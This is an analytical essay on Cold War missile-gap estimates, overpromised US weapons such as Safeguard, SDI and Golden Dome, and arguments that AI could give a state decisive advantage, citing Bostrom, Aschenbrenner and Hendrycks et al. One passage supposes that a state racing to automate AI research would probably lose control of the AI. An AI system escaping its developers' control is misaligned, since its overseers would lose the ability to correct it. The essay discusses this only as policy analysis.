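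The table compares two sets of forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had. The true numbers come from a history by CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter in Bird and Bird.

| | Most agencies, February 1960 | Air force, February 1960 | Most agencies, June 1961 | Army and navy, June 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | "a few" | 4 |
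| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 50–100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |

The armed services had a stake in these numbers, because a large Soviet missile force meant more money for the air force and less for the army and navy. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington in 1958 that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. The CIA had counted six, and a committee that looked for more found none. Lanphier replied that a missile needed about twenty tests before it was ready, so six could not be right if the Soviet Union was about to deploy a hundred. He was right that the two figures conflicted, but the error was in the forecast rather than the test count.

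Analysts were reluctant to conclude from a lack of evidence that there were few missiles. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on the subject, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, and he found no sign of them. But U-2 flights had covered only part of the country, and they ended when the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. Soviet secrecy also made the lack of evidence hard to interpret. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack, Annex C* (1961), the CIA's paper on the evidence, notes that Soviet officials withheld even the name of the missile test site, though Western newspapers were already printing it.

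Eisenhower was less worried because he had asked what became of the bomber gap. His staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, reviewed the old estimates and reported that they had rested on false assumptions about factories. Eisenhower could therefore judge the new forecast against similar earlier ones. Symington and most other Democrats did not know that the agencies disagreed, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

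In August 1960, the first successful flight of Corona, an American spy satellite, brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights over the Soviet Union had. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September this evidence had led most agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25, though the air force still believed there had been about 50 that summer.

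### Whether the Soviet Union had four missiles

The best-known figure for the Soviet force comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, a research institute that the air force funded. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) he recalled a 1961 intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union had "exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk in northern Russia. Belfield repeats the figure and dates the estimate to 7 June 1961. The American Prospect (1994) had already attributed the same count to an estimate from later in 1961.

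The June estimate does not support this. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA's declassified text, puts the probable force at 50 to 100 launchers. Its figure of "two to four" refers to sites, each with several launchers. The estimate equates 50 to 100 launchers with 10 to 15 sites, and at that ratio two to four sites would have held roughly 10 to 27 launchers.

Ellsberg himself gave a later date. He told The Real News Network that he learned the number in September 1961 from colleagues in the Pentagon, who broke the rules by telling him because he had no clearance for satellite intelligence. That date is plausible, because a memorandum of 6 September, published by the U.S. State Department, calls the June figure "probably too high". But the next formal estimate, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* of 21 September, gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers. It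 states that there might be as few as two launchers at Plesetsk, but that "four or more is also possible". Ellsberg may have heard a figure for Plesetsk and remembered it as the official national total.

Four is a good figure for the Soviet ICBM force of 1961, although neither the June nor the September estimate gave it as the national total. In October 1963, with better evidence, the agencies reported in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63* (1963) that the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM on only four launchers at one site. That count excludes the test range, from which the Soviet Union could also have fired a few missiles.

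Ellsberg argued that the figure contradicted the belief that the Soviet Union was preparing to conquer the world, because the country could have built many more missiles. The CIA's annex supports his claim about capacity, with a calculation that one large factory could have made 200 to 300 missiles by mid-1961. But there was also a technical reason to hold back. The first Soviet ICBM was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas, and each launch site had to store at least five large rail tank cars of propellant for every missile. According to the September estimate, Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these missiles and wait for a smaller one. Waiting would have made little sense for a government planning an early surprise attack, though a government that wanted a large force later might have done so.

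### What the United States built

By Ellsberg's count, the United States had about forty ICBMs in autumn 1961, ten times as many as the Soviet Union. The American Prospect puts the American total at 185. On either count the United States was ahead, and it kept building. After Sputnik, the government had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The largest missile programme was Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM that crews could keep ready to fire in underground silos.

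Ellsberg recalled that the air force wanted at least 1,600 Minuteman missiles and at one point 10,000. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought he could justify about 400, but feared that Congress would revolt at anything below 1,000. The United States eventually deployed 1,000. Raymond Garthoff, an official who took part in a government review of the new intelligence, recalled that the group concluded the planned forces were still adequate but did not ask whether they were now too large.

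### Whether the races were mistakes

Belfield argues that the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up were "sprints" against rivals who were not sprinting, and that they mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. By his estimate, the atomic bomb may have arrived a decade early and the American ICBM force about five years early. Soviet spies stole designs from the Manhattan Project, so without it the Soviet bomb would also have come later. He adds that states might have had a better chance of agreeing to control the bomb if nobody had built one until after Stalin's death in 1953. He thinks secrecy prolonged both mistakes because the people who doubted the race could not make their case in public.

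He accepts that the Manhattan Project was reasonable insurance, and writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the American scientists were "surely right" to press for it, given what they knew in 1942. A rough calculation supports him. If a German bomb would have lost the Allies the war, and avoiding defeat was worth everything the American government was spending, then spending 1 per cent of that money on the bomb was worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of defeat by at least one percentage point. Einstein later called signing the letter the one great mistake of his life, but said the danger of a German bomb gave him some justification.

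The insurance argument justifies the spending only as far as it reduced the risk from a German bomb, though, and building an American bomb did nothing to slow the German one. The Allies could attack the German programme directly for much less money, as when a handful of Norwegian commandos wrecked the equipment at the heavy-water plant in February 1943. Better intelligence would also have cost little compared with the factories, and the Allies could have learned from it earlier that they no longer needed the insurance.

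The Soviet Union later built both atomic bombs and ICBMs, so American restraint could only have delayed them. It set up a bomb laboratory in 1943, two years before Hiroshima, and tested its first bomb in August 1949. By October 1963 it had more than 100 ICBM launchers in service. The American agencies then forecast that it would have 400 to 700 by mid-1969, but this time their forecast was too low, and it had about a thousand.

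Belfield's figure of five years seems too long for missiles if it refers to the technology. Eisenhower had given Atlas the highest priority in 1955, two years before anyone spoke of a missile gap, and the Soviet Union had been working on long-range rockets since soon after the war. The false alarm better explains how many missiles the United States built, and how quickly, than why it had ICBMs at all. By building so many in response to it, the United States may also have encouraged the Soviet build-up it had feared. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from the Soviet Union.

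American intelligence had also underestimated the Soviet Union. In 1945 Groves expected it to need up to twenty years to build an atomic bomb, a clear case of the fallacy of the last move. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most likely date, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb the following month. Kaplan writes that the head of naval intelligence, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, refused for years afterwards to believe that the Soviet Union had built one. His service then produced some of the most accurate forecasts of Soviet missiles. An official choosing between the navy's and the air force's forecasts in 1960 would therefore have had good reason to distrust the navy's, even though they were nearly right.

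Officials can judge a technology correctly and still misjudge their rivals' progress with it. The Americans were right that an atomic bomb would work and that missiles would transform nuclear war, but they overestimated the German bomb programme and the Soviet missile force, and underestimated the Soviet bomb programme. No test of an American weapon could have shown them what Germany or the Soviet Union was building. The corrections came from captured papers, numbers on aircraft tails, satellite photographs and, in 1949, radioactive dust that an American aircraft collected over the Pacific.

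## American weapons promised as revolutionary, 1958 to 2026

By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had the large missile force that American analysts had wrongly expected it to have years earlier. American officials kept overestimating what their own next weapon would do against that force. Their most persistent hope was for a defense that could shoot missiles down. The army began working on one in the late 1950s, and the government still funds the effort.

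### From Nike Zeus to Safeguard

The army's first design, Nike Zeus, would have fired a nuclear-armed interceptor at each Soviet warhead. In 1961 the army's research director told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of it. Five years later the secretary of the army said engineers had solved all the major problems of its successor, Nike-X. Lin quotes both men as early examples of technological optimism.

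Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, repeatedly refused to deploy either system. According to *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010), he expected an early system to become obsolete quickly and feared an arms race between missiles and defences. His department's comparisons also suggested that spending the same money on civil defence and on helping American missiles get through Soviet defences would save more American lives.

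President Johnson overruled McNamara in 1967. China had just tested a hydrogen bomb, and Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM (anti-ballistic missile) gap" in the next election, much as Kennedy had used the missile gap in 1960. McNamara agreed to a thin defence called Sentinel, which would protect the country against the few simple missiles China might build. People who lived near the chosen sites objected to the nuclear interceptors. In March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used nearly the same equipment but would mainly defend American missile silos.

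Safeguard's supporters disagreed about its purpose. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that they held "at least two fundamentally different views". Some wanted to protect only the silos, because they thought defending cities would provoke the Soviet Union. Others saw Safeguard as the first step towards defending cities. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50, and the vice-president cast the deciding vote in favour.

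Each part of the system performed satisfactorily in tests. The long-range Spartan missile could reach warheads at altitudes of up to 100 miles, and the faster Sprint would intercept any that got past it. But space has no air to slow a light decoy, so it travels alongside the real warhead, and radar may not be able to tell them apart. Lower down, air resistance slows the decoys and separates them from the warhead. Sprint worked at that height, but it could protect only a small area, and the country had about 200 major urban centres.

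Silos were easier to defend, because the defenders could ignore any warhead that was going to miss. But each site relied on one large radar to guide its interceptors. Destroying that radar would disable the site, and a nuclear explosion high overhead could black out part of the radar's view. The army had asked for two radars at each site but did not get them.

The people building Safeguard knew about these weaknesses. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned the administration that the system would meet its specifications but have very little military value. One army analysis found that the first two sites would save only 20 of the country's 1,000 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack.

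The army finished only one site, near Grand Forks, North Dakota. It became fully operational on 1 October 1975, the date set four years earlier, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977). Members of Congress voted to close it the next day. By the middle of 1976 the army had removed all the missiles and kept one radar for early warning.

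Schwartz (1997), in *Missile Defense*, puts Safeguard's cost at nearly $6 billion, or $21.5 billion in 1996 prices. Spinardi's figure of more than $30 billion is in 2010 prices, so the two roughly agree. Safeguard may have partly justified this spending by helping in negotiations. In 1967 the Soviet premier rejected McNamara's plea to limit missile defences, but in 1972, while Safeguard was under construction, the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting them. The treaty and its 1974 protocol also left the United States with a single site, which the latest Soviet missiles could easily overwhelm.

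### Multiple warheads and the last move

Those Soviet missiles carried several warheads each, a design the United States had deployed first. American officials wanted multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, partly because the Soviet Union was building its own missile defence around Moscow. The extra warheads would give the defenders more to shoot at and make up for the growing number of Soviet missiles. In 1971 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, described MIRVs as the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons.

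In a 1969 article, the physicist Herbert York had already called the mistake in this reasoning the fallacy of the last move, because officials who make it forget that the rival moves next. York had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory and been the first chief scientist of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and he opposed Safeguard. American officials had relied on their country's skill at making small warheads, but the Soviet Union soon caught up by putting its own MIRVs on larger missiles.

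Putting several warheads on each missile made both countries' land-based missiles more tempting targets than they had been before. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 50 enemy missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 50. With ten warheads on each missile, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80. In a crisis, each government has a reason to fire first, if only because it fears that the other will. Both countries could still retaliate with missiles on submarines, which were much harder to find.

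In the rule for funding a weapon, copying usually lowers V by shortening the advantage. Here copying arguably made V negative, because a world where both sides had MIRVs was more dangerous for the United States than one where neither did. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about that world a few years earlier. The Soviet Union might have developed MIRVs anyway, in which case American restraint would only have delayed the danger. York published his warning before the first MIRVs entered service, so Lin is too generous when he writes that such overoptimism is easiest to recognise in retrospect.

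### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a plan to shield the whole country from Soviet attack with layers of satellites, lasers and non-nuclear interceptors. Its director, General James Abrahamson, said the United States could do almost anything technically if it decided to. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, called the goal "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions" to any problem.

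By Schwartz's count, the United States spent $51 billion on missile defence between 1983 and early 1997, in 1996 prices. Lin notes that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) itself never led to a deployed defensive weapon. In 1993 the government renamed the organisation running SDI and shifted its focus to defences against shorter-range missiles, so some of the research may have been useful later. SDI's planned missile shield failed partly because much of the technology did not exist and the Soviet Union could have countered it with decoys, extra warheads or attacks on the satellites.

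SDI's defenders often argue that it still succeeded by putting pressure on the Soviet Union. The prospect of an expensive competition in electronics and computing, where the Soviet Union was weakest, may have persuaded Soviet leaders that they needed arms control and economic reform. A weapon can have this effect without working, as long as the rival believes it might work.

The best evidence for the argument comes from the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, offered very large cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine its SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement. Gorbachev would hardly have made such cuts depend on limiting a programme he thought harmless.

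A few months later, however, Gorbachev dropped the condition for intermediate-range missiles, and in December 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing them, though SDI research was continuing. Soviet scientists had advised him that countermeasures would be much cheaper than the shield. The Soviet Union had been spending a very large share of its income on its armed forces since long before 1983, and there is no clear sign that SDI caused a further surge. It did launch a test craft for a space-based laser in 1987, which failed to reach orbit, but work on the laser had begun in the 1970s. Even without SDI, the stagnant Soviet economy and the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s gave Gorbachev ample reason for reform.

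SDI therefore probably mattered in the arms talks of 1985 to 1987, but the case that it brought down the Soviet Union is weak. It may also have kept the United States from securing the much deeper arms cuts on offer at Reykjavik. Reagan had presented the program to the public as a shield rather than a way to pressure Moscow, and he even offered to share the technology with the Soviets.

### A laser, an army and a gun

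Work on laser weapons continued after SDI with the airborne laser, a modified Boeing 747 carrying a chemical laser powerful enough to destroy a ballistic missile soon after launch. Sheila Widnall, air force secretary in the 1990s, said it might belong with the atomic bomb, the satellite, the jet engine, stealth and the microchip. The programme cost about $5 billion. In 2010 the laser destroyed a missile in a test, but the government put the aircraft into storage at the end of 2011.

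The aircraft would have had to stay close to the launch site, because the laser had a limited range and a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. Robert Gates, who had been defence secretary until that summer, described the plan as "a fleet of laser-bearing 747s circling slowly inside enemy air space". Anyone could have seen this problem without building a laser, so it should not have been left until after the test.

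In the early 2000s the US Army planned to replace much of its heavy armour with Future Combat Systems, a network of lighter vehicles, drones, ground robots, sensors and precision weapons. The lighter vehicles would be easier to fly to distant wars, and better information was supposed to make up for their thinner armour by letting crews find the enemy before the enemy found them. But in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the army was already fighting, crews had no such warning of roadside bombs and close-range ambushes. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cited this problem when he cancelled the vehicles in 2009, after the programme had cost at least $19 billion.

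Like the British tank brigades in Kuo's account, the army had planned to give up protection it knew was useful for an advantage it had not yet demonstrated. It still had its heavy tanks when the programme ended, so the mistake wasted money and time but did not leave it without armour in a major war.

The navy lost far less on the rail gun, which it cancelled in 2021. Officials and contractors had promised a "revolutionary leap" in naval guns, with shells that would travel more than 200 nautical miles. The gun fired projectiles at more than five times the speed of sound, but the navy never solved the problems with the barrels and power supply. It spent $500 million over fifteen years, or roughly $33 million a year. That may have been a reasonable price for a project with a small chance of success, and the navy had not built a fleet around the gun before knowing whether it would work.

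The navy shifted some of its attention to hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at similar speeds and whose makers describe them in much the same terms. Lin reports that Ukrainian defences intercepted many of the hypersonic missiles Russia has fired at Ukraine, and that the rest did little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defence of the United States against missile attacks by any country, including Russia and China. In May he said that the system, now called Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion. He promised that it would be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029 (Michigan Public, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026).

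A year later, a much higher estimate came from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the non-partisan agency that calculates the cost of government plans for Congress.

| Date | Source | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | President Trump | $175 billion | A complete system in about three years |
| March 2026 | General Michael Guetlein, head of the programme | $185 billion | The Pentagon's own design, over ten years |
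| May 2026 | CBO | $1.2 trillion | A design that follows the president's order, built and run for 20 years |
| May 2026 | CBO | $448 billion | The same design without interceptors in space |

The estimates cover different periods and systems, so the gap between them does not show how far the Pentagon has underestimated the cost. The CBO had to devise its own design because the Pentagon kept the actual design secret. Guetlein has said that outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of that design, but the Pentagon refused the CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

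Most of the difference comes from interceptors in space. *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the CBO assumed 7,800 satellites, which could engage up to ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time. So many are needed because a satellite in low orbit passes over any one launch site for only a few minutes and is too far away to help for the rest of each orbit. By the CBO's figures, the space layer would cost about $740 billion, or $74 billion for each missile it can engage at once.

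An enemy can respond by launching an eleventh missile. McNamara's department had found sixty years earlier that defence cost more than offence in this competition, and satellites have not obviously changed that. The CBO thought its design could handle an attack by a smaller power such as North Korea, or a small attack by Russia or China. It also warned, according to Breaking Defense, that a full-scale attack by Russia or China could overwhelm the system, and that no defence works perfectly every time.

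In September 2026 Guetlein narrowed the programme's aim, saying it was giving priority to defence against attacks by rogue states and against "decapitation", a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The Pentagon now plans a first stage by the summer of 2028, made mostly by connecting equipment it already has, and a second by 2035 that will use new technology such as lasers. The 2028 deadline looks close to the president's original one, but it applies to a much smaller system. MeriTalk points out that the full system is due about seven years later than he promised.

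Earlier missile defences had shrunk in the same way. Sentinel was a reduced version of a defence against the Soviet Union, and SDI's organisation ended up working on defences against shorter-range missiles. The smaller aim may be more sensible, since a defence has a much better chance against a handful of missiles than against hundreds. But a government that needs protection only from North Korea can compare the prices of different ways to provide it, and the president's order did not require that comparison.

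The Pentagon is at least buying the space interceptors in stages. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests in a prize contest, and flight tests begin in 2027. Each team that passes the next stage will win $126 million, and the contest should pay out $3.2 billion in total. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst, objects in Defense One (2026) that a working prototype will not show whether the system can grow as fast as the threat. Whether an interceptor could hit its target was never the main doubt about Safeguard either.

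By November 2026 Congress had provided nearly $25 billion, and the programme's deputy director said that all of it was under contract. She also said the command system had passed several tests, though the Pentagon has released few details. Further funding is less certain because the Pentagon asked for only $398 million for 2027 through the normal budget and $17.1 billion through a special bill, which the Senate's majority leader thought unlikely to pass. Guetlein warned in August that the programme could not survive unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*).

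Senators responsible for defence spending have since offered Golden Dome another $9.4 billion through the normal budget. They support the programme but noted how far the CBO's estimate was from the figures the programme office had given them. Their bill would require an independent estimate within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). If it passes, Congress will get that estimate after most of the first $25 billion has been committed.

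### The technologies that worked

In the same decades the United States also made some very successful investments in military technology. From the 1970s it developed precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft, better sensors and the networks to connect them, in order to stop a larger Soviet army in Europe without using nuclear weapons. That war never came, but in 1991 the United States and its allies used these weapons against Iraq, whose forces followed the Soviet model. After weeks of bombing, a ground campaign of 100 hours drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, with very few coalition casualties.

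The victory doesn't prove that the same weapons would have won in Europe, because Iraq was much weaker than the Soviet Union and its army was fighting in open desert. But the weapons made a large difference in a real war, which SDI and the rail gun never did. Their success also counts against the view that technology is a bad answer to a shortage of soldiers. Kuo expects the worst gambles when a country has more commitments than it can meet with numbers alone. The United States was in that situation, and its gamble on these weapons succeeded.

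The advantage had limits. In 2003 similar weapons quickly destroyed Iraq's regular forces, but they were much less useful against the insurgency that followed. China studied both wars and built its own long-range missiles and sensors to keep American ships and aircraft at a distance. This took years, though, and a lead of one or two decades can be worth its cost.

GPS took longer to overcome the doubts government auditors raised in 1977. It became indispensable only after the 1991 war, once engineers had made receivers small enough to fit in almost every vehicle and guided weapon. Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy defence secretary, has made a similar point about electricity, whose main military use was to run radios, radar and computers rather than to electrocute enemy soldiers.

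Lin explains this history with Amara's law, after the futurist Roy Amara, who said that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Early forecasts concentrate on the most obvious use, which often disappoints. Later, engineers solve the practical problems and people find uses nobody had planned.

GPS fits only the second half of the law, since the auditors of 1977 were too pessimistic from the start. The rail gun fits the first half, and nobody knows whether it will ever fit the second. The law does not specify when the long run begins, so supporters of any failed weapon can say that it needs more time. Over almost seventy years, missile defence has improved greatly against short-range missiles, but defending the whole country against a large nuclear attack still looks out of reach.

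### Why the optimism recurs

Lin attributes the recurring optimism to both psychology and the way armed services work, but his evidence is much better for some causes than for others.

The planning fallacy is the habit of estimating a project from its own plan and ignoring how long similar projects took. Lin's example is a national missile defence built in three years for $175 billion, which is plainly modelled on Golden Dome. Golden Dome's date has slipped by years, so the estimate was wrong, but we can't tell from the delay whether the president sincerely believed in three years or chose the figure to win support.

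Motivated reasoning means demanding less evidence for welcome claims than for unwelcome ones. Lin uses it to explain why officials expected the American lead in MIRVs to last. They badly wanted it to last, so they accepted weak evidence that it would. Lin fairly calls this account plausible, but he has evidence only of what the officials believed, not of how they came to believe it. Kuo's British tank officers, who explained away one failed exercise after another, are a better documented case.

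For more direct evidence of the can-do culture, Lin quotes a RAND study of Future Combat Systems, which found that managers felt they had to keep "a positive attitude" to motivate people rather than dwell on problems. Abrahamson's and Weinberger's remarks about SDI show the same attitude, although Weinberger was a civilian politician selling the programme to the public. This evidence doesn't establish that the attitude caused either failure. Gloomier managers might have run into the same technical problems, but they would probably have reported them sooner.

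Lin supports his point about rivalry between the services mostly with general observations, such as a joke that the navy's true enemy is the air force, and does not trace any of his failed programmes to that rivalry. The history of Safeguard suggests that competition for money does make a service optimistic about the weapon it wants next, but may also make it harsh about the one it already has. The army won the missile defence mission in the late 1950s over the air force's protests, then lobbied for years to deploy Nike Zeus. But by January 1970 it wanted money for a newer defence of missile silos, and a memo to Kissinger complained that the army was "vigorously poormouthing" Safeguard.

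Deliberate optimism, called strategic misrepresentation, is the hardest kind to prove. Lin infers it from managers' incentive to keep a programme from being cancelled before they can show its worth. He admits that outsiders usually can't tell whether a manager is misleading them or has convinced himself.

The Nixon administration's papers on Safeguard, which Spinardi used, are a rare record of what officials said in private. In March 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that they could not claim the system would work except against accidental launches, early Chinese attacks, surprise attacks on bombers and very limited attacks on the silos. The next month he sent a colleague the names of scientists who probably favoured it, under the title "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM". After the Senate vote, Nixon boasted that he had watched the press closely to knock down intelligence reports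 that might hurt his case. These papers come closer to showing deliberate misrepresentation than any of Lin's examples. But Nixon and Kissinger seem to have thought the limited protection was worth having, and they did not want to give up a weapon without getting something in return.

Lin also chose his main cases because people had made grand claims for them, and most of those cases failed. Judging whether grand claims are a warning sign requires knowing how often people also made them about weapons that succeeded, as they certainly did about the atomic bomb. Lin accepts that some optimism is necessary, since nobody would build anything new if everyone assumed it would fail.

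## How decisive advantage became a reason for states to spend on AI, 2014 to 2026

The idea that AI could give one state a decisive advantage began in philosophy rather than in the armed services, where missile defence began. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to whether one AI project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a new Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. In 2026, the Pentagon asked for $46 billion for AI computing "to build enduring strategic advantage".

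### From a definition to a race

Bostrom called a lead decisive if it was large enough for complete world domination. The leader could be a state, a company or the AI itself. The lead required depends on what everyone else has. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Bostrom's argument was mainly about speed. If an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before the next one began, even if it was only a few months ahead. If the same progress took decades, rivals would have time to copy or steal it. In earlier races the runner-up had usually been a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. A lead of that length gives one side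 control of the world only if the technology improves enormously during that time. Bostrom did not recommend racing. He feared that competing projects would neglect safety, and he wanted developers to build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

Politicians soon made a simpler version of the claim. In 2017 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of leading the field by 2030. By April 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

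Some researchers objected early. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict, whether or not anyone was really racing. They wanted researchers to describe AI development in ways that promote cooperation. *Killer Apps* similarly argued to a foreign-policy audience that rushing out unsafe systems endangered each country more than falling behind.

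CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) raised a different objection. It called AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, whose value comes from wide use across an economy. On this view, countries would compete over many different uses of AI, not in a single military race that one of them could win.

The best-known case for racing is *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He extrapolated recent growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies of it to do AI research, which might fit a decade of progress into a year. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, would soon follow.

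Aschenbrenner supported the military part of his argument with the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition was, by his estimate, 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. If superintelligence packed that much progress into a few years, he argued, a country that reached it a year or two early could win just as easily, perhaps even against a nuclear power. He wanted a long American lead partly for safety, because it would let the United States stop for some months to fix a dangerous system, which a country only just ahead would not dare to do. He thought China could still catch up by stealing American research and building power stations faster. He expected the US government to be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

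In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress, put AGI first among its recommendations. It advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, and it wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a DX rating, the highest priority the Pentagon can attach to an order. (The V-2's backers had spent years fighting for the German equivalent.) The commission had much more evidence that China was investing heavily in AI than that its government was trying to build AGI.

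### Wonder weapons, sabotage and dominance

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research institute RAND took a more cautious approach in a paper on five national security problems that AGI might cause. Mitre presented it to a Senate subcommittee the next month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). The first problem was the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon". His example was an AI so good at finding weaknesses in computer networks that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the enemy unable to strike back in kind.

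Mitre used the German term without its usual irony, but he claimed only that AGI might produce such a weapon. His second problem, a broad shift in national power, points to a different policy. He told the senators that adopting a technology well had mattered more in the history of military innovation than inventing it first. He also warned that beliefs about AGI could matter as much as AGI itself, because a state might arm or attack after misjudging what its rival could do. Still, he wanted officials to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to prepare for the possibility that China would get ahead.

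Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accepted most of Aschenbrenner's premises but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They distinguished two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its rivals in most ways but leave them able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would let it stop even that retaliation, for example by finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down every missile.

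They thought a state might get there by handing AI research over to AI. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade's work would take a year. The first state to do this might then keep its lead for years or indefinitely. They also thought a state that tried this at full speed would probably lose control of the AI.

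The three nevertheless opposed the commission's Manhattan Project, because they did not expect China to wait while the United States built a weapon that could dominate it. The data centres would be easy to see by satellite, and a rival could attack them with cyberattacks or missiles. They named the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In the rule for funding a weapon, the commission treated the American project as a way to keep China from building the weapon first, which makes r positive. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the project was more likely to provoke sabotage, which lowers p, and possibly war. They wanted governments to deter each other from attempting a monopoly, keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and compete by making more chips and drones at home.

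The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was less apocalyptic. Its full title begins "Winning the Race", and its introduction says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. But it describes the prize as having the largest AI ecosystem, meaning the companies, chips and software that other countries build on, and with it the power to set standards and gain economic and military benefits. Most of its measures concern regulation, permits for data centres, exports of American AI and controls on chips, and it gives few spending figures.

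### What governments have requested, announced and spent

Many of the largest sums in the news are requests or announcements, and the figures below should not be added together.

| Programme | Amount | Stated purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military AI and autonomy, 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous vehicles and AI | Requested in 2025 |
| US military drones and autonomy, 2027 | $53.6 billion | Adapting to drone warfare | Requested; not passed by late November 2026 |
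| US military AI computing, 2027 | $46 billion | "Enduring strategic advantage" | Requested; not passed by late November 2026 |
| Genesis Mission, US agencies | over $5 billion | Doubling scientific productivity in a decade | Commitments announced in July 2026 |
| US Energy Department's AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | Largely the Genesis Mission | Requested; both houses of Congress refused |
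| Chinese government guidance funds | about $184 billion | Building up industry | Estimated investment in AI firms, 2000 to 2023 |
| China's national AI fund | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | Young AI companies | Set up in January 2025 |
| European Union AI "gigafactories" | €20 billion | European computing for large models | Announced in February 2025 |
| UK AI plan | £2 billion | Economic growth and British computing | Allocated in June 2025 |

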